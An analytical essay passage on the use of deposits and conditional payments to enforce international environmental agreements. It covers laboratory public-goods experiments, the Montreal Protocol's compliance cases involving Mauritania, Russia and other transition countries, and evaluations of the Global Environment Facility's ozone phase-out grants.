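Refusing to pay the deposit doesn't help either. One refusal cancels the scheme, and if everyone then keeps their tokens, as the theory predicts, each player makes 60 cents instead of 120. Paying the deposit and contributing in full is therefore an equilibrium, since no player can do better by changing course alone. Refusing can also be an equilibrium, because if two players refuse, neither can restore the scheme by paying alone. The scheme may therefore fail because players expect it to.

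In a 2007 version of the paper, Gerber and Wichardt argue that deposits suit international agreements, which have no court that can collect fines. The institution holding the deposits, which they suggest could be the World Bank, only has to resist demands to return forfeited money. It can also leave it to the players to prove that they contributed, whereas a body that imposes fines would normally have to prove that they did not.

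The scheme requires players to have enough money for the contribution and the deposit together. In the Indiana game, a player with only 60 cents to cover both could promise at most four tokens, because those cost 40 cents and need a deposit of about 20 cents. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting an ambitious goal into yearly steps, so that players can reuse the same deposit once the holder returns it. That would help poor countries, though they would still need enough money for the first deposit.

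Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in the laboratory. Groups came close to the highest possible earnings when an agreement took effect only if everyone joined. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when an agreement could take effect with only some of the players.

The payoffs in the four-player game may explain this. If three members are enough and they contribute everything, each earns 90 cents, while the player who stayed out earns 150. The deposit stops members from cheating, but every player would rather be the one who stays out. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports a similar problem in an experiment where players could either stay out or join and then cheat. Enforcing compliance improved it only when participation was also enforced. In another experiment,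 by McEvoy (2008), groups provided less of the public good because members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. The groups provided significantly more when the rules required everyone to join.

Few treaties can be put off until every state joins. Requiring every state to join also gives each one a veto, which it could use to demand a better deal, and the basic deposit scheme does not allow for that kind of bargaining.

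*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), a later experiment, found that deposits remained highly effective when players were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable helped. Cherry and McEvoy think the deposits helped players coordinate. Someone who sees the others put money down has a reason to expect them to contribute, and may then be willing to contribute too. If so, part of the benefit comes from paying the deposit, not from the fear of losing it.

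More recently, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, studied refunds of the contributions themselves, as when a donor to a charity project can ask for the money back. Optional refunds that people chose afterwards did relatively poorly. This is weak evidence about deposits, which players get back only if they have done their part.

### Losing a gift and losing a deposit

A state that breaches a treaty ends up 100 million dollars poorer than if it had complied, whether it misses a payment of that amount or forfeits a deposit of the same size. In a simple model of deterrence, the two threats are equally strong, provided the state is equally sure that the payer or deposit holder will do as it says.

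Forfeiting a deposit might still feel different from missing a reward of the same size. Many psychologists and economists believe that people mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, a tendency known as loss aversion. A finance minister who has to explain why the country lost its deposit may be in more trouble than one who has to explain why a foreign grant never arrived.

None of these experiments shows whether it matters if the money at stake is a promised bonus or a deposit. To test that, researchers would have to promise one group a bonus for contributing and take a deposit of the same size from another, with identical final earnings and the same automatic rule. The deposit experiments compare groups that have deposits with groups that play the ordinary game. Andreoni and colleagues come closer. Their responders paid the same to add money as to remove it, and removing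 it worked better. But those responders had to pay for either choice, whereas a fund that withholds a payment saves money.

Payments give states a reason to join, which deposits do not, but somebody must fund them every year for every state that complies. A deposit costs its owner little more than lost interest, and the holder needs only enough income to cover its running costs. But a state that posts a deposit has to trust the holder to return it, just as a state that expects payments has to trust the fund to make them.

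### Treaties are harder than the games

The Indiana players saw every contribution as soon as a round ended, and in the deposit scheme the holder always knows who has paid their share. If the holder discovered only one breach in five, the deposit in the four-player game would have to exceed 150 cents instead of 30, but a player starts the round with only 60. Duell (2023) used a more realistic design in *Cooperation through Collective Punishment and Participation*. Players saw only unreliable signals of what each person gave, but they knew the total exactly, and a group could commit in advance to punishing everyone if cooperation fell short of a target. This rule could suit a treaty whose overall result is easier to measure than each state's share, although it would punish honest states along with those that cheat.

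The rules of a deposit game also determine who gets a refund, so nobody has to face an angry government that wants its money back. The games therefore leave out the payer's reluctance to withhold refunds, which may be the biggest weakness of real funds. Mekvabishvili's *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas* separates inspection from punishment, so inspectors may check a player without a penalty following. But the experimenter still sets the rule, and players cannot lobby to change it.

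A player who cheated in the Indiana game gained at most 30 cents a round. An experiment with such small stakes can show whether people respond to incentives, but not whether a government would give up a weapon or a profitable industry for money. Players could also comply by clicking a button, whereas a government may try to comply and fail.

Players also knew which round would be the last, and rewards worked worst in that round. A fund that pays for a phase-out has a last round too, and the state has less to lose by cheating as the final tranche approaches. The fund may therefore need to hold back a large part of the money until the end. A government that expects to deal with the same donors for decades may behave better than a student in the last round of an experiment, but the laboratory results cannot be used to estimate how much better.

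## The Montreal Protocol's cases of the 1990s: Mauritania, Russia and Eastern Europe

Unlike players in the laboratory, who could always pay their share, the governments in the ozone treaty's first serious cases said they could not. Russia warned in 1995 that it and four other transition countries might miss the deadline for giving up CFCs, and it wanted money and more time. The treaty's compliance procedure was then five years old and had dealt mostly with missing paperwork.

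### The procedure and its list of measures

The 1987 Protocol contained only a short article promising a compliance procedure later. The United States had proposed an elaborate one near the end of the talks, but Victor reports that some European negotiators thought it was a ploy to clutter the agenda. The parties adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and the final one in 1992. By then the United States had become less enthusiastic, because under a strong procedure it might have been found in breach over its contributions to the Multilateral Fund.

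A case can formally reach the Implementation Committee in three ways. Another party can complain in writing, the Secretariat can raise a problem it has come across, or a party can report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and still can't. The Committee looks for an "amicable solution" to recommend to the parties. A state involved in a case may attend the discussion but may not help write or adopt the recommendation. This rule mattered in 1995 because Russia was a member of the Committee.

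The parties also agreed on an "indicative list" of measures they might take. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, a legal study of the Russian case, sets out its three items:

- A: assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data.
- B: cautions.
- C: suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade and funding.

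Money therefore appears twice in the list, as help under item A and as something a party can lose under item C. The list doesn't oblige the parties to do anything, and the lawyers who drafted it could not agree on anything stronger. In 1998 the parties worked through the list item by item in a warning to Russia. Victor had thought in 1996 that the list had changed nobody's behaviour and never would, which was too pessimistic, at least about its use.

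### Mauritania's missing figures

Mauritania had not reported its baseline data, which are figures for a fixed base year. For the main CFCs and halons, these were production, imports and exports in 1986.

In August 1995 the Committee had two countries, Algeria and Mauritania, on its list of those that had an approved national programme but had reported no base-year data. Algeria had just sent its figures. According to the minutes, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995), the Committee told the Secretariat to write to Mauritania, explain that it would lose its Article 5 status unless the parties decided otherwise, and give it until their meeting in December. The letter was also to suggest that Mauritania ask the UN agencies for help.

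Mauritania sent no data for three months. The Committee began its next ordinary meeting on 27 November and recommended that the parties withdraw Mauritania's status. The Meeting of the Parties was due to open in Vienna on 5 December, with a draft decision ready for adoption. Mauritania then sent the data.

The August letter had already named the penalty, so the only change was that the penalty now looked closer and more likely. In the earlier model's terms, discovery was certain from the start, because anyone can see that a country has not filed a report. Until it saw the draft decision, Mauritania may have expected the parties to excuse it.

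But governments often report just before a deadline. In 1993 the Committee had invited nine countries to explain why they had sent no base-year data. Five of them brought the data to the meeting or sent it shortly before, although no rule then tied their funding to it. A deadline and some embarrassment can evidently get some countries to report without a threat to their funding. Complying was also easy for Mauritania. The Multilateral Fund paid for the data collection, outside consultants often did the work, and the Protocol accepted estimates. The case shows that a threat to withhold funding can produce a report, but it is weak evidence on whether the same threat could get a country to close a factory.

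This was partly why the rule covered only base-year data. Donor countries had pushed for the rule in 1994, and Committee members from developing countries insisted that its terms allow for the difficulty of gathering figures. Once a country had a funded programme, a single set of historical figures was a modest request, whereas annual reports required an office to keep working year after year. One Committee member pointed out in August 1995 that countries were often unable to continue reporting once the consultants who did the initial survey had left.

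The rule would have been hard to extend fairly because countries failed to report for different reasons. According to UNEP, of nine countries that should have been able to report, Guatemala had changed government, five had the data but were held up by administrative delays, and Fiji, Panama and Zambia had not answered reminders. A fund that cut off all nine would have treated countries with administrative delays the same as those that did not reply. Annual reporting was the bigger problem. By 1995 about half the parties had not reported their data for 1993. The Committee suggested that the parties might take a decision on funding for countries that reported once and then stopped, and Victor thought a grace period of two or three years would make such a rule reasonable.

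### Russia asks for more time

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, with the same duties as Western ones. Within weeks of the Soviet collapse, Russia ratified the 1990 London Amendment, which extended the treaty to more chemicals. Under the timetable that the parties tightened in 1992, Russia had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996, apart from a few exempt uses. It met its obligations through 1995 without converting its factories, because industry had slumped, as its own government admitted.

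Other countries depended on the outcome because Russia was the region's only major producer of CFCs and the main supplier of ozone-depleting substances to at least 20 transition countries.

Russia first warned the parties in October 1994. In May 1995 it made a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine to the working group that prepares the annual meetings. The same month Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, wrote to the parties, and his government issued a decree on first steps towards compliance. In August the group made a second joint statement, without Poland but with Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, which had not yet joined the treaty. In it they specified their request, a five-year grace period from January 1996 during which CFC consumption would stay at or below its 1994 level.

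Russia supported its request with three legal arguments. First, it argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol. That was true of the original treaty, but Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment. Second, it argued that the Soviet collapse counted as *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from a duty, or as a fundamental change of circumstances. Werksman finds legal opinion too divided to say whether either rule would have excused Russia. He thinks Russia raised them to win sympathy and make the other parties uneasy, since it never tried to leave the treaty. Third, it argued that the ozone treaty should give transition countries more flexibility because newer treaties, such as the 1992 climate convention, did so. The parties largely ignored this last argument.

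Russia also complained of unfairness, with some reason. By some calculations its income per head was lower than Brazil's, yet Brazil could draw on the Multilateral Fund while Russia was supposed to pay into it. At the same time, Werksman notes, Russia was lobbying to join the OECD, a group of rich countries.

Russia wanted to take its request directly to the Meeting of the Parties, where it could have bargained politically. In August 1995 the Committee instead treated the joint statement and Chernomyrdin's letter as a self-report under the compliance procedure. Werksman calls this a bold step, because Russia had never described the documents that way. Russia did not resist, and its delegates came to the meetings.

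This turned a request for a new deadline into an admission of a coming breach, and the parties began discussing how Russia would return to compliance. It also let the Committee consider each country separately. Its president said that there was no legal basis for a general exemption. The Committee found that the Russian decree was "a first step" but contained too little information to act on. It asked for production and consumption figures and a schedule, and mentioned that its recommendations might include restrictions on Russian trade. Russia promised more information by 10 October.

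### Decision VII/18, clause by clause

In November the Committee and the Russian delegation failed to agree on monitoring and trade, so the Committee sent its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties without Russia's full consent. The parties adopted most of them in December as UNEP's *Decision VII/18*.

In the first two paragraphs, the parties recorded that the Committee had treated the statement as a self-report and had consulted Russia. In the third, they noted that Russia was complying in 1995 but probably would not be in 1996, when the Committee would return to the matter. They granted no grace period, so the original deadline stayed in force. In the fourth and fifth, they acknowledged Russia's efforts to supply data and stressed the urgency of further cuts.

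Paragraphs 6 and 7 concern Russia's promises. Russia had promised to explain, by the end of January 1996, its political commitment to the phase-out plan, how it would finance and administer the plan in each industry, the stages of the phase-out, and how it would enforce the rules, especially on trade. Paragraph 8 deals with exports.

In paragraph 9 the parties recommended that funders consider helping Russia, on five terms:

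1. Funders should consult the Committee and the secretariats.
2. Russia should report every year on its progress against its own schedule.
3. The reports should cover trade and recycling as well as the usual data.
4. They should arrive in time for the Committee to review them.
5. If any questions arose about Russia's reporting or its actions, disbursement should be "contingent on the settlement of those problems with the Implementation Committee".

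The last term is unusually broad. Any unresolved question could hold up the money, because the term doesn't name a tonnage that Russia must reach or a document it must file. It also put the burden on Russia. An open question was supposed to stop payment until Russia had satisfied the Committee, so delay hurt Russia more than it hurt the donors. The 1994 rule had put a similar burden on Mauritania, which stood to lose its status unless the parties decided otherwise.

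The condition had two weaknesses. First, the ozone treaty's parties had no authority over the GEF. They could only make recommendations, and the money was at risk only because the GEF had chosen to wait for their advice. Second, Russia could keep receiving money while missing the treaty's phase-out deadline. This was deliberate, because the money was meant to end the breach. The condition tested whether Russia was following its plan and answering questions about it.

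### Exports, and adoption over Russia's objection

The Protocol let industrialised countries keep making a limited amount of CFCs after the phase-out to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, which had more time to phase them out. Russia hoped to earn hard currency in this market. The Committee proposed that Russia export only to the industrialised parties within the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the association of former Soviet republics. A group of developing countries, which Werksman describes as Russia's competitors in this market, wanted an explicit ban on sales to developing countries.

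The compromise was muddled. In paragraph 8 the parties allowed Russia to export to those CIS members and told it to make sure nobody there resold the chemicals to other parties. They did not mention direct sales to developing countries, and Werksman doubts whether the parties had banned anything.

Russia still objected strongly. It argued that the measures on the indicative list had to be used in order, so the parties should have tried assistance and then cautions before trade measures, and it demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, by established practice, a decision opposed by only one party passed by consensus, with the objection recorded in the report. The parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation about the Fund's legal status. Werksman thinks this "consensus minus one" may matter more for the treaty's future than the content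 of the decision, because no system can discipline a member that can veto its decisions.

Russia could have made two better arguments: that the parties had not yet found it in breach, and that they were asking it to answer for resales outside its territory. It reserved the right to reconsider how it would implement the Protocol, but by February 1996 it had told the Secretariat that it was restricting exports and using licences to prevent resale. Werksman judged Russia's anger out of proportion to the trade it stood to lose.

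### How the GEF released the money

In May 1995, before the treaty's parties acted, the GEF Council, the fund's governing body, included the first Russian projects in its work programme, among them a grant of $8.6 million to replace CFCs in aerosols. The Council did so on the understanding that Russia would give the parties its national phase-out programme and explain how it planned to deal with its unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund.

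The Council then suspended approval of further ozone projects. The main reason was developing countries' fear that the transition countries would drain the GEF while failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund, rather than Russia's coming breach. Approvals were to resume after the Council had reviewed its eligibility rules. This first hold on the money therefore came largely from a dispute between two groups of recipients and should not be counted as a penalty for missing the phase-out.

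The next decision fits the idea of conditional payment better. Before approving a second tranche, the Council asked the Implementation Committee for its opinion. In March 1996 the Committee advised the GEF to look favourably on speeding up help for projects already proposed, but to judge future ones in light of further information from Russia. The Council approved the tranche that spring, on condition that the Ozone Secretariat first tell the GEF's chief executive that Russia had satisfactorily answered the Committee's March questions.

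For years the Committee asked Russia for base-year data, or even estimates, and received nothing usable. Russia completed the data only after its case became formal and the Committee refused to approve Russia's plan without them. It produced a national programme with yearly benchmarks in October 1995 and revised it in November. In February 1996 its environment minister sent a formal commitment to the treaty along with the news about exports.

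All of this was paperwork, though some of it was valuable. Victor reports that many observers privately doubted the Russian figures and that nobody had an independent way to check them. Werksman cites a Worldwatch Institute report that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled everything the EU was allowed to make that year. If that is even roughly right, a large secret trade existed while Russia was officially in compliance, and withholding money over unanswered questions would not have revealed it.

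Russia's debt to the Multilateral Fund, which stood at over 54 million dollars in April 1996, also escaped the pressure. The debt was more than six times the first GEF grant. When the Council asked for an explanation, Russia replied that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help.

### Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland

The other four countries met the Committee on 31 August 1995. UNEP's second *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995), which covers that meeting, shows how much their situations differed.

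| Country | Problem expected in 1996 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Needed about 100 tonnes of one CFC to service refrigerators; hoped to buy recycled supplies | Committee accepted its assurance that it would probably comply |
| Bulgaria | Expected to need about 500 tonnes a year until 1998 | No action until the 1996 meeting |
| Belarus | Wanted five more years | Plan demanded; aid made contingent on settling questions |
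| Ukraine | Some 40 enterprises used the chemicals; could not say how long it would be in breach | Same as Belarus |

Belarus and Ukraine received decisions much like Russia's, with the same clause on disbursement. Both also agreed to stop exporting, though they had less to lose than Russia because they produced little or nothing to sell. The Committee judged the plans of all three countries inadequate and asked for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment.

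Bulgaria's case bears on the earlier worry that paying countries to comply rewards them for appearing unable to comply. An expert adviser told the Bulgarian delegate that his figures seemed very high compared with Poland's. The delegate answered that they described the worst case and would be much lower with help from the GEF, which had agreed in principle that May to provide about $10 million. The answer may have been honest, since the money would buy new equipment. But a government exaggerating to get a grant would have said the same thing, and the Committee had no way to tell the difference. It asked Bulgaria to send revised estimates.

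In Ukraine's case, the Committee's president said there would be no GEF assistance unless the Committee received comprehensive information and the parties made a suitable decision. The prospect of a grant also explains why countries reported their own breaches, which they would otherwise have had little reason to do. The money therefore made breaches easier to discover, at least among countries that wanted help. Victor thinks that pressing these countries over their unpaid contributions at the same time might have scared them off.

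### The later decisions on Russia

At the end of 1996 the parties formally found Russia in breach. In UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* they also noted considerable progress, asked for details of every shipment by February 1997, and kept disbursement contingent on any problems being settled with the Committee.

A year later, in UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, the parties expected the breach to continue but recommended that the GEF continue to view Russian projects favourably. They did not repeat the clause on contingent disbursement. Russia had supplied the shipment details, and since July 1996 it had exported only to CIS members and developing countries. The parties described this as in line with the 1995 decision, and so settled the old ambiguity about developing countries in Russia's favour.

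The parties were more exact in 1998, when UNEP's *Decision X/26* recorded that Russia's consumption of CFCs had fallen by about 41 per cent in a year, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996 (weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer). Production of the main CFCs in 1996 was 16,770 tonnes, 40 per cent below the benchmark of 28,000 in Russia's own programme. Russia may have done very well, but given the condition of its industry, it is at least as likely that the benchmark was easy to meet.

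Russia now committed itself to cutting consumption of the main CFCs to 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to ending production by 1 June 2000. As long as it kept to the schedule, the parties would treat it like a member in good standing and support its funding, under item A of the indicative list. They also issued a formal caution under item B. If Russia missed its commitments, they would consider measures under item C, which could include cutting off trade in the chemicals concerned. Russia had demanded this order of measures in 1995, but the parties now had dates and tonnages to judge Russia by.

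Russia's funding also continued. The title page of the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) shows that the third tranche came up for approval in May 1999. In their decisions of these years, the parties delayed Russia's funding and attached questions to it, but they never recommended cancelling it. The next section covers what the projects achieved.

### Did the threat make the difference?

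Victor concludes that the Committee's "soft" methods of discussion, publicity and advice worked better because they had a "hard" edge. Questioning alone was enough for countries that could easily comply. In the harder cases, including Mauritania and Russia, countries supplied the data only when the questioning came with political or economic pressure.

The before-and-after comparison for Russia supports him. The Committee requested the same missing data in both 1993 and 1995, but by 1995 Russia wanted something that depended on the answer. However, the Committee was also discussing trade restrictions by then, and Russia's weak economy left it dependent on the goodwill of Western governments in many other ways. Werksman expected the GEF's grants to outweigh the vaguely worded export limits and described the promised aid as "a powerful backstop of conditionality to a still fragile compliance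 system". In his later article, Victor credits both the compensation and the threat of trade sanctions. The case doesn't allow either of them to separate the effect of the money from that of the trade threat.

Victor also calls conditionality a blunt instrument, useful in extreme cases but hard to apply to a country that is trying in good faith and runs into unexpected trouble. The Russian case suggests a partial remedy. The GEF paid in tranches and asked for answers before each one, so it could press Russia without abandoning a half-converted factory. But this approach also meant that Russia always had a fairly easy way to get the next payment.

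Withholding money might also stop the phase-out, though this risk may have been smaller in Russia. The treaty's technical experts observed that doing nothing could speed up the phase-out, because companies that relied on CFCs would go bankrupt. They advised against it because thousands of people across the region would lose their jobs. Withholding might therefore have done little harm to the ozone layer, but the donors would have been blamed for unemployment in a country they were trying to stabilise. Russia could reasonably guess that they would not withhold the money.

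His second objection is that a fund can't withhold money from a state that receives none, and no change to how payments are withheld can fix this. Several industrialised countries were late with their annual data, and Italy persistently failed to pay its contributions, but neither the Multilateral Fund nor the GEF was paying them anything. The rule therefore affected only poorer members, which helps to explain why developing countries distrusted it.

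Victor's most serious warning is that withholding payments could drive states out of the treaty. He thinks so many developing countries joined mainly because of the trade restrictions against outsiders and the Multilateral Fund's payments. If the Fund often refused to pay, a group of them might leave and make the chemicals outside the treaty. Russia faced a milder form of this choice, since it could legally have withdrawn after giving notice. Werksman suggests it stayed because leaving would have ended its sales to developing countries and its trade with members in some products containing the chemicals, and would have angered the governments whose help it needed.

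The threat to withhold was therefore safe to use on Russia partly because leaving the treaty would have hurt Russia more than staying. This depended on trade restrictions that were separate from the fund, and on Russia being nearly alone. If a dozen developing countries had left together, they could have traded with one another, and the restrictions would have hurt them less. For this reason, Victor recommended using the threat sparingly, and the parties did so in the 1990s.

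## What the Global Environment Facility's conditions achieved in the transition countries

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which had the final say on Russia's ozone grants, set its own conditions for every transition country that wanted money to phase out ozone-depleting substances.

### What a country had to do first

The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) covers the grants to 18 countries and sets out the conditions for receiving them. A country had to ratify the Montreal Protocol and its London Amendment and write a country programme, which was a national plan with figures on the production and use of ozone-depleting substances and a list of projects to fund. A country in breach of the Protocol also needed the Implementation Committee's approval. The Committee negotiated benchmarks with each government, and the parties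 to the Protocol adopted them in formal decisions. The parties took 38 decisions on 15 of the countries.

Many of these decisions mentioned possible sanctions. Many of the countries then missed dates or quantities they had agreed to, but they kept their grants and the parties never imposed a sanction on any of them. The absence of sanctions therefore does not show that the threat was enough to secure compliance.

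The ratification rule shows the effect of a condition largely separate from the effect of the aid, because a government needs no new equipment to ratify a treaty. The GEF required countries to ratify the London Amendment, but it paid several that had not ratified the next one, the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Belarus ratified the London Amendment in 1996 and the Copenhagen Amendment only in 2007. Tajikistan ratified them in 1998 and 2009, and Kazakhstan still had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment when the evaluators reported.

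The prospect of money may therefore have led some governments to ratify sooner. But eight other countries ratified both amendments on the same day, and the Copenhagen Amendment covers more chemicals, which gave governments other reasons to wait before ratifying it. The GEF also seems to have applied its rule loosely, since Kazakhstan's project began in 2000 but the country ratified the London Amendment only in July 2001.

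### Russia's grant

Russia received the largest grant by far. The World Bank's completion report on the main project, *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004), puts it at 41.2 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account. That was worth about 60 million dollars when the GEF approved the project in 1996. The World Bank managed the project and paid out the money in three tranches.

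| Tranche | Approved | Planned in 1996 | Spent by 2004 | Yearly consumption ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1996 | $8.6 million | $6.3 million | 3,050 tonnes |
| Second | 1998 | $35.0 million | $18.8 million | 4,840 tonnes |
| Third | 1999 | $16.4 million | $27.2 million, including $7.8 million for closing plants | 1,144 tonnes |

Before each release of money, the GEF had to approve a programme of factory projects. The World Bank checked that each factory was likely to survive financially and that its new process was safe, since many factories were replacing CFCs with flammable gases. It also expected owners to pay part of the cost. These checks kept money away from many failing firms. But they applied only to individual factories, so a factory could pass all of them while Russia was missing its treaty deadlines.

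The project was due to end in December 2001 but ended in June 2004, with about $7.7 million of the grant unspent. The World Bank mainly blames Russia's natural resources ministry, which held up routine approvals from 2001 to 2003 even though the Bank extended the deadline several times. Sixteen more approved projects could have used the money.

The episode suggests that withholding payments has limited power, although Russia did not lose this money as a punishment. The ministry failed to do the paperwork that would have secured 7.7 million dollars. One likely reason is that the money would have gone to factories and repair firms, so the officials who had to act had little to gain. A threat to stop paying would have faced the same problem.

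The Bank had trouble with individual firms too. Altaivitaminy, which made medical sprays, accepted equipment worth about $820,000 but did not pay for its own share of the conversion and went on using CFCs. By then the Bank had nothing left to withhold and could only argue that the Russian government should return some of the money. The Bank recommended that future grants tie continued payment to tests of the government's performance, and that factories receive money only as they complete their own preparations.

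The project ended about 9,000 tonnes of consumption a year, a little under 60 per cent of its original target of 15,354. The World Bank nevertheless judges that the project "substantially exceeded" its objective, citing a phase-out of 17,645 tonnes a year. That total includes about 8,600 tonnes of production, the GEF's share of the plant closures, whereas the target covered only consumption. Part of the shortfall in consumption was harmless, because some factories had shrunk or partly converted before the new equipment was running.

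### Most of the fall came first

The table shows what happened to ODS in Russia as a whole, using figures from both World Bank reports, the GEF Evaluation Office and, for 1995, the parties' decision. The counts cover slightly different chemicals, so only large changes are meaningful.

| Year | Consumption (tonnes) | Production (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 70,000 | 118,000 |
| 1992 | 48,929 | 74,513 |
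| 1995 | 20,990 (CFCs only) | – |
| 1996 | 13,827 | – |
| 1998 | under 10,000 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | – | 18,778 |
| 2000 | – | 28,975 |

The grant agreement took effect in September 1996. Consumption that year was already about 80 per cent below its 1990 level, mainly because industry had collapsed. According to the World Bank's progress report of May 1999, the first two tranches had cut yearly consumption by 2,500 tonnes. That is about 4 per cent of the fall since 1990.

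Production then doubled between 1998 and 2000. The World Bank gives these figures in a table note without explaining them. The most likely cause is stockpiling, since the factories knew a ban was coming. The GEF Evaluation Office confirms that Russia made and stored ODS after the project began. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so chemicals in storage count as consumed.

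This late surge made the project look better because the World Bank calculated the GEF's share of the production phase-out from output in 2000, the last and highest year. With the 1998 figure, the project's total would be about 13,000 tonnes, below the target that the Bank says it exceeded.

The stockpiling also helps explain why two evaluations of the same grant disagree. The World Bank credits it with cutting consumption by about 9,000 tonnes, at 4.49 dollars a kilogram. The Evaluation Office, which counted from Russia's highest reported consumption, credits it with 25,584 tonnes, at 1.74 dollars. That is more than the Office elsewhere credits to the GEF's grants in all 18 countries combined. A fund that pays for results would have to settle such disagreements before paying, and a government that could raise its starting figure by stockpiling would have an obvious reason to do so.

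### Paying seven factories to close

The original grant covered only the firms that used ODS, not the producers. The World Bank soon concluded that this was a mistake, because customers in Russia and neighbouring countries had little reason to change while Russian factories kept selling cheap CFCs. The Bank therefore organised a separate scheme, the Special Initiative, to pay all seven producers to close their ODS plants permanently. Funding came to about 26 million dollars, most of it from Western governments and 7.8 million from the GEF.

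The World Bank's progress report sets out the terms donors agreed in Moscow in October 1998. Independent experts had to approve a detailed closure plan and a method of checking it. The producers would get 30 per cent of the compensation once all of them had signed agreements, and the other 70 per cent after independent inspectors had verified that all the production facilities were permanently closed. Read literally, the terms made each firm's final payment depend on the other six closing their facilities too, much as the deposit schemes in the laboratory needed every player to join.

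Production stopped in December 2000, and the plants closed permanently by June 2001, according to the World Bank. They could make 140,000 tonnes a year, nearly five times their output in their final year. The Bank formally verified the closures in July 2002 and confirmed them on visits in 2003 and 2004. Some firms used the compensation to start making substitutes for ozone-depleting substances.

These conditions suited withholding much better than those of the main grant. Most of the money had not yet been paid when the factories had to act. The recipient was the firm that controlled the equipment, and inspectors could see whether a plant was running. The payment also compensated the firm for closing and did not have to match the cost of new machines, so a firm could profit from the deal and would lose that profit if the money was withheld.

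Even so, the factories might have closed without the threat. The Russian government was banning production at the same time, and the owners knew their legal market was disappearing. Russia also ended production about six months after the deadline it had accepted in 1998, and the parties did not impose the trade measures they had warned of. A firm that delayed closure kept its claim to the final payment and could go on selling in the meantime.

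The closures also did not end the use of CFCs in Russia. In 2009 the GEF Evaluation Office reported that CFCs were still easy to buy there, with labels suggesting they came from China. Russia was also using CFCs legally in medical sprays and the aerospace industry, under exemptions it requested every year.

### What the evaluators found elsewhere

The evaluators reported that the GEF approved 183 million dollars for the 18 countries and spent about 138 million. They studied Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan in depth, drew on shorter field studies in ten other countries, and reviewed the remaining four from documents. They also surveyed 71 firms that had received help, of which 54 were still in business in 2009. To compare the GEF with the Multilateral Fund, they matched their four main cases with Brazil, Cameroon, Egypt and Romania by consumption, population and national income.

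| Country | GEF money spent | Result | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $44.6 million, without the plant closures | Gave up halons six months late and most CFCs in 2000 | Project office closed in 2004; few trained customs officers |
| Ukraine | $21.2 million | Ended use of halons and two solvents before 2002; imported CFCs for medical sprays until 2005 under an exemption | Ozone office had no staff when evaluators visited |
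| Kazakhstan | $5.4 million | Phased out 564 of a planned 679 tonnes; gave up CFCs a year late | Imports of a banned pesticide resumed |
| Uzbekistan | $3.2 million | Phased out all 142 planned tonnes and met its 2002 deadline | Smuggled CFCs cheaper than substitutes |

The countries differed widely in how well they could catch smugglers. In Uzbekistan, the project trained more than 320 customs officers and inspectors and supplied 19 machines for identifying refrigerants. Officials detected many illegal shipments. Ukraine's customs officers got no such equipment from the project and reported no cases, although CFCs were on sale in the country. Kazakhstan received 100 machines but trained only 61 of its roughly 5,000 officers. Some officers told the evaluators that they had no law for stopping illegal ODS at the border, even though imports were banned. The number of seizures therefore reflects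 how well a country inspects shipments more than how much smuggling occurs, and a fund that cut payments to countries with many seizures would penalize those with the most thorough inspections.

Some grants were also far too generous. Uzbekistan's state refrigerator factory received money for a plant making 250,000 refrigerators a year, but from 2003 it made an average of 4,760 a year. The evaluators calculate that the grant was about ten times what the Multilateral Fund's guidelines would have allowed. The factory received the surplus as equipment, which gave the GEF no extra leverage once it was installed.

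The agencies that handled the money were often late themselves. In Uzbekistan, the first payment came 17 months after the project was signed. The GEF approved further support for the country's ozone office in April 2007, but the office was still waiting for it in May 2009. When complying governments wait years for their money, no one can infer from a delay that the payer is displeased.

Nine of the 18 countries later joined the European Union, and the evaluators found that these nine generally did better. They passed ozone laws early and kept tightening them after the grants ended, whereas several of the others let theirs go out of date. The GEF should not get credit for this difference, because the future members also had EU membership to gain.

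### Did the grants cause the phase-out?

The 18 countries together consumed about 304,000 tonnes of ODS in 1986, about 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. Consumption had thus fallen by about 93 per cent before most of the money arrived. The evaluators say that the GEF contributed to ending about 19,260 tonnes of yearly consumption, which is almost the entire fall after 1996.

They argue that without the grants, consumption would have risen again as the economies recovered. Instead, consumption fell while national income grew, and they conclude that GEF money helped bring this about. That is plausible for factories that could not have afforded new machines. But the treaty's deadlines, import bans, preparation for EU membership and the end of Russian supply after 2000 could each have had the same effect.

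The evaluators acknowledge that they could conclude little from their data. They had hoped to compare these countries with similar ones outside the treaty, but by July 2008 only Timor-Leste and San Marino had not joined. In the published data, a zero could mean that a country had used no ozone-depleting substances or that it had not reported. Only the World Bank could provide figures for its annual payments, so the evaluators could not compare consumption with payments over time. They also lacked data on chemical prices and the quality of government.

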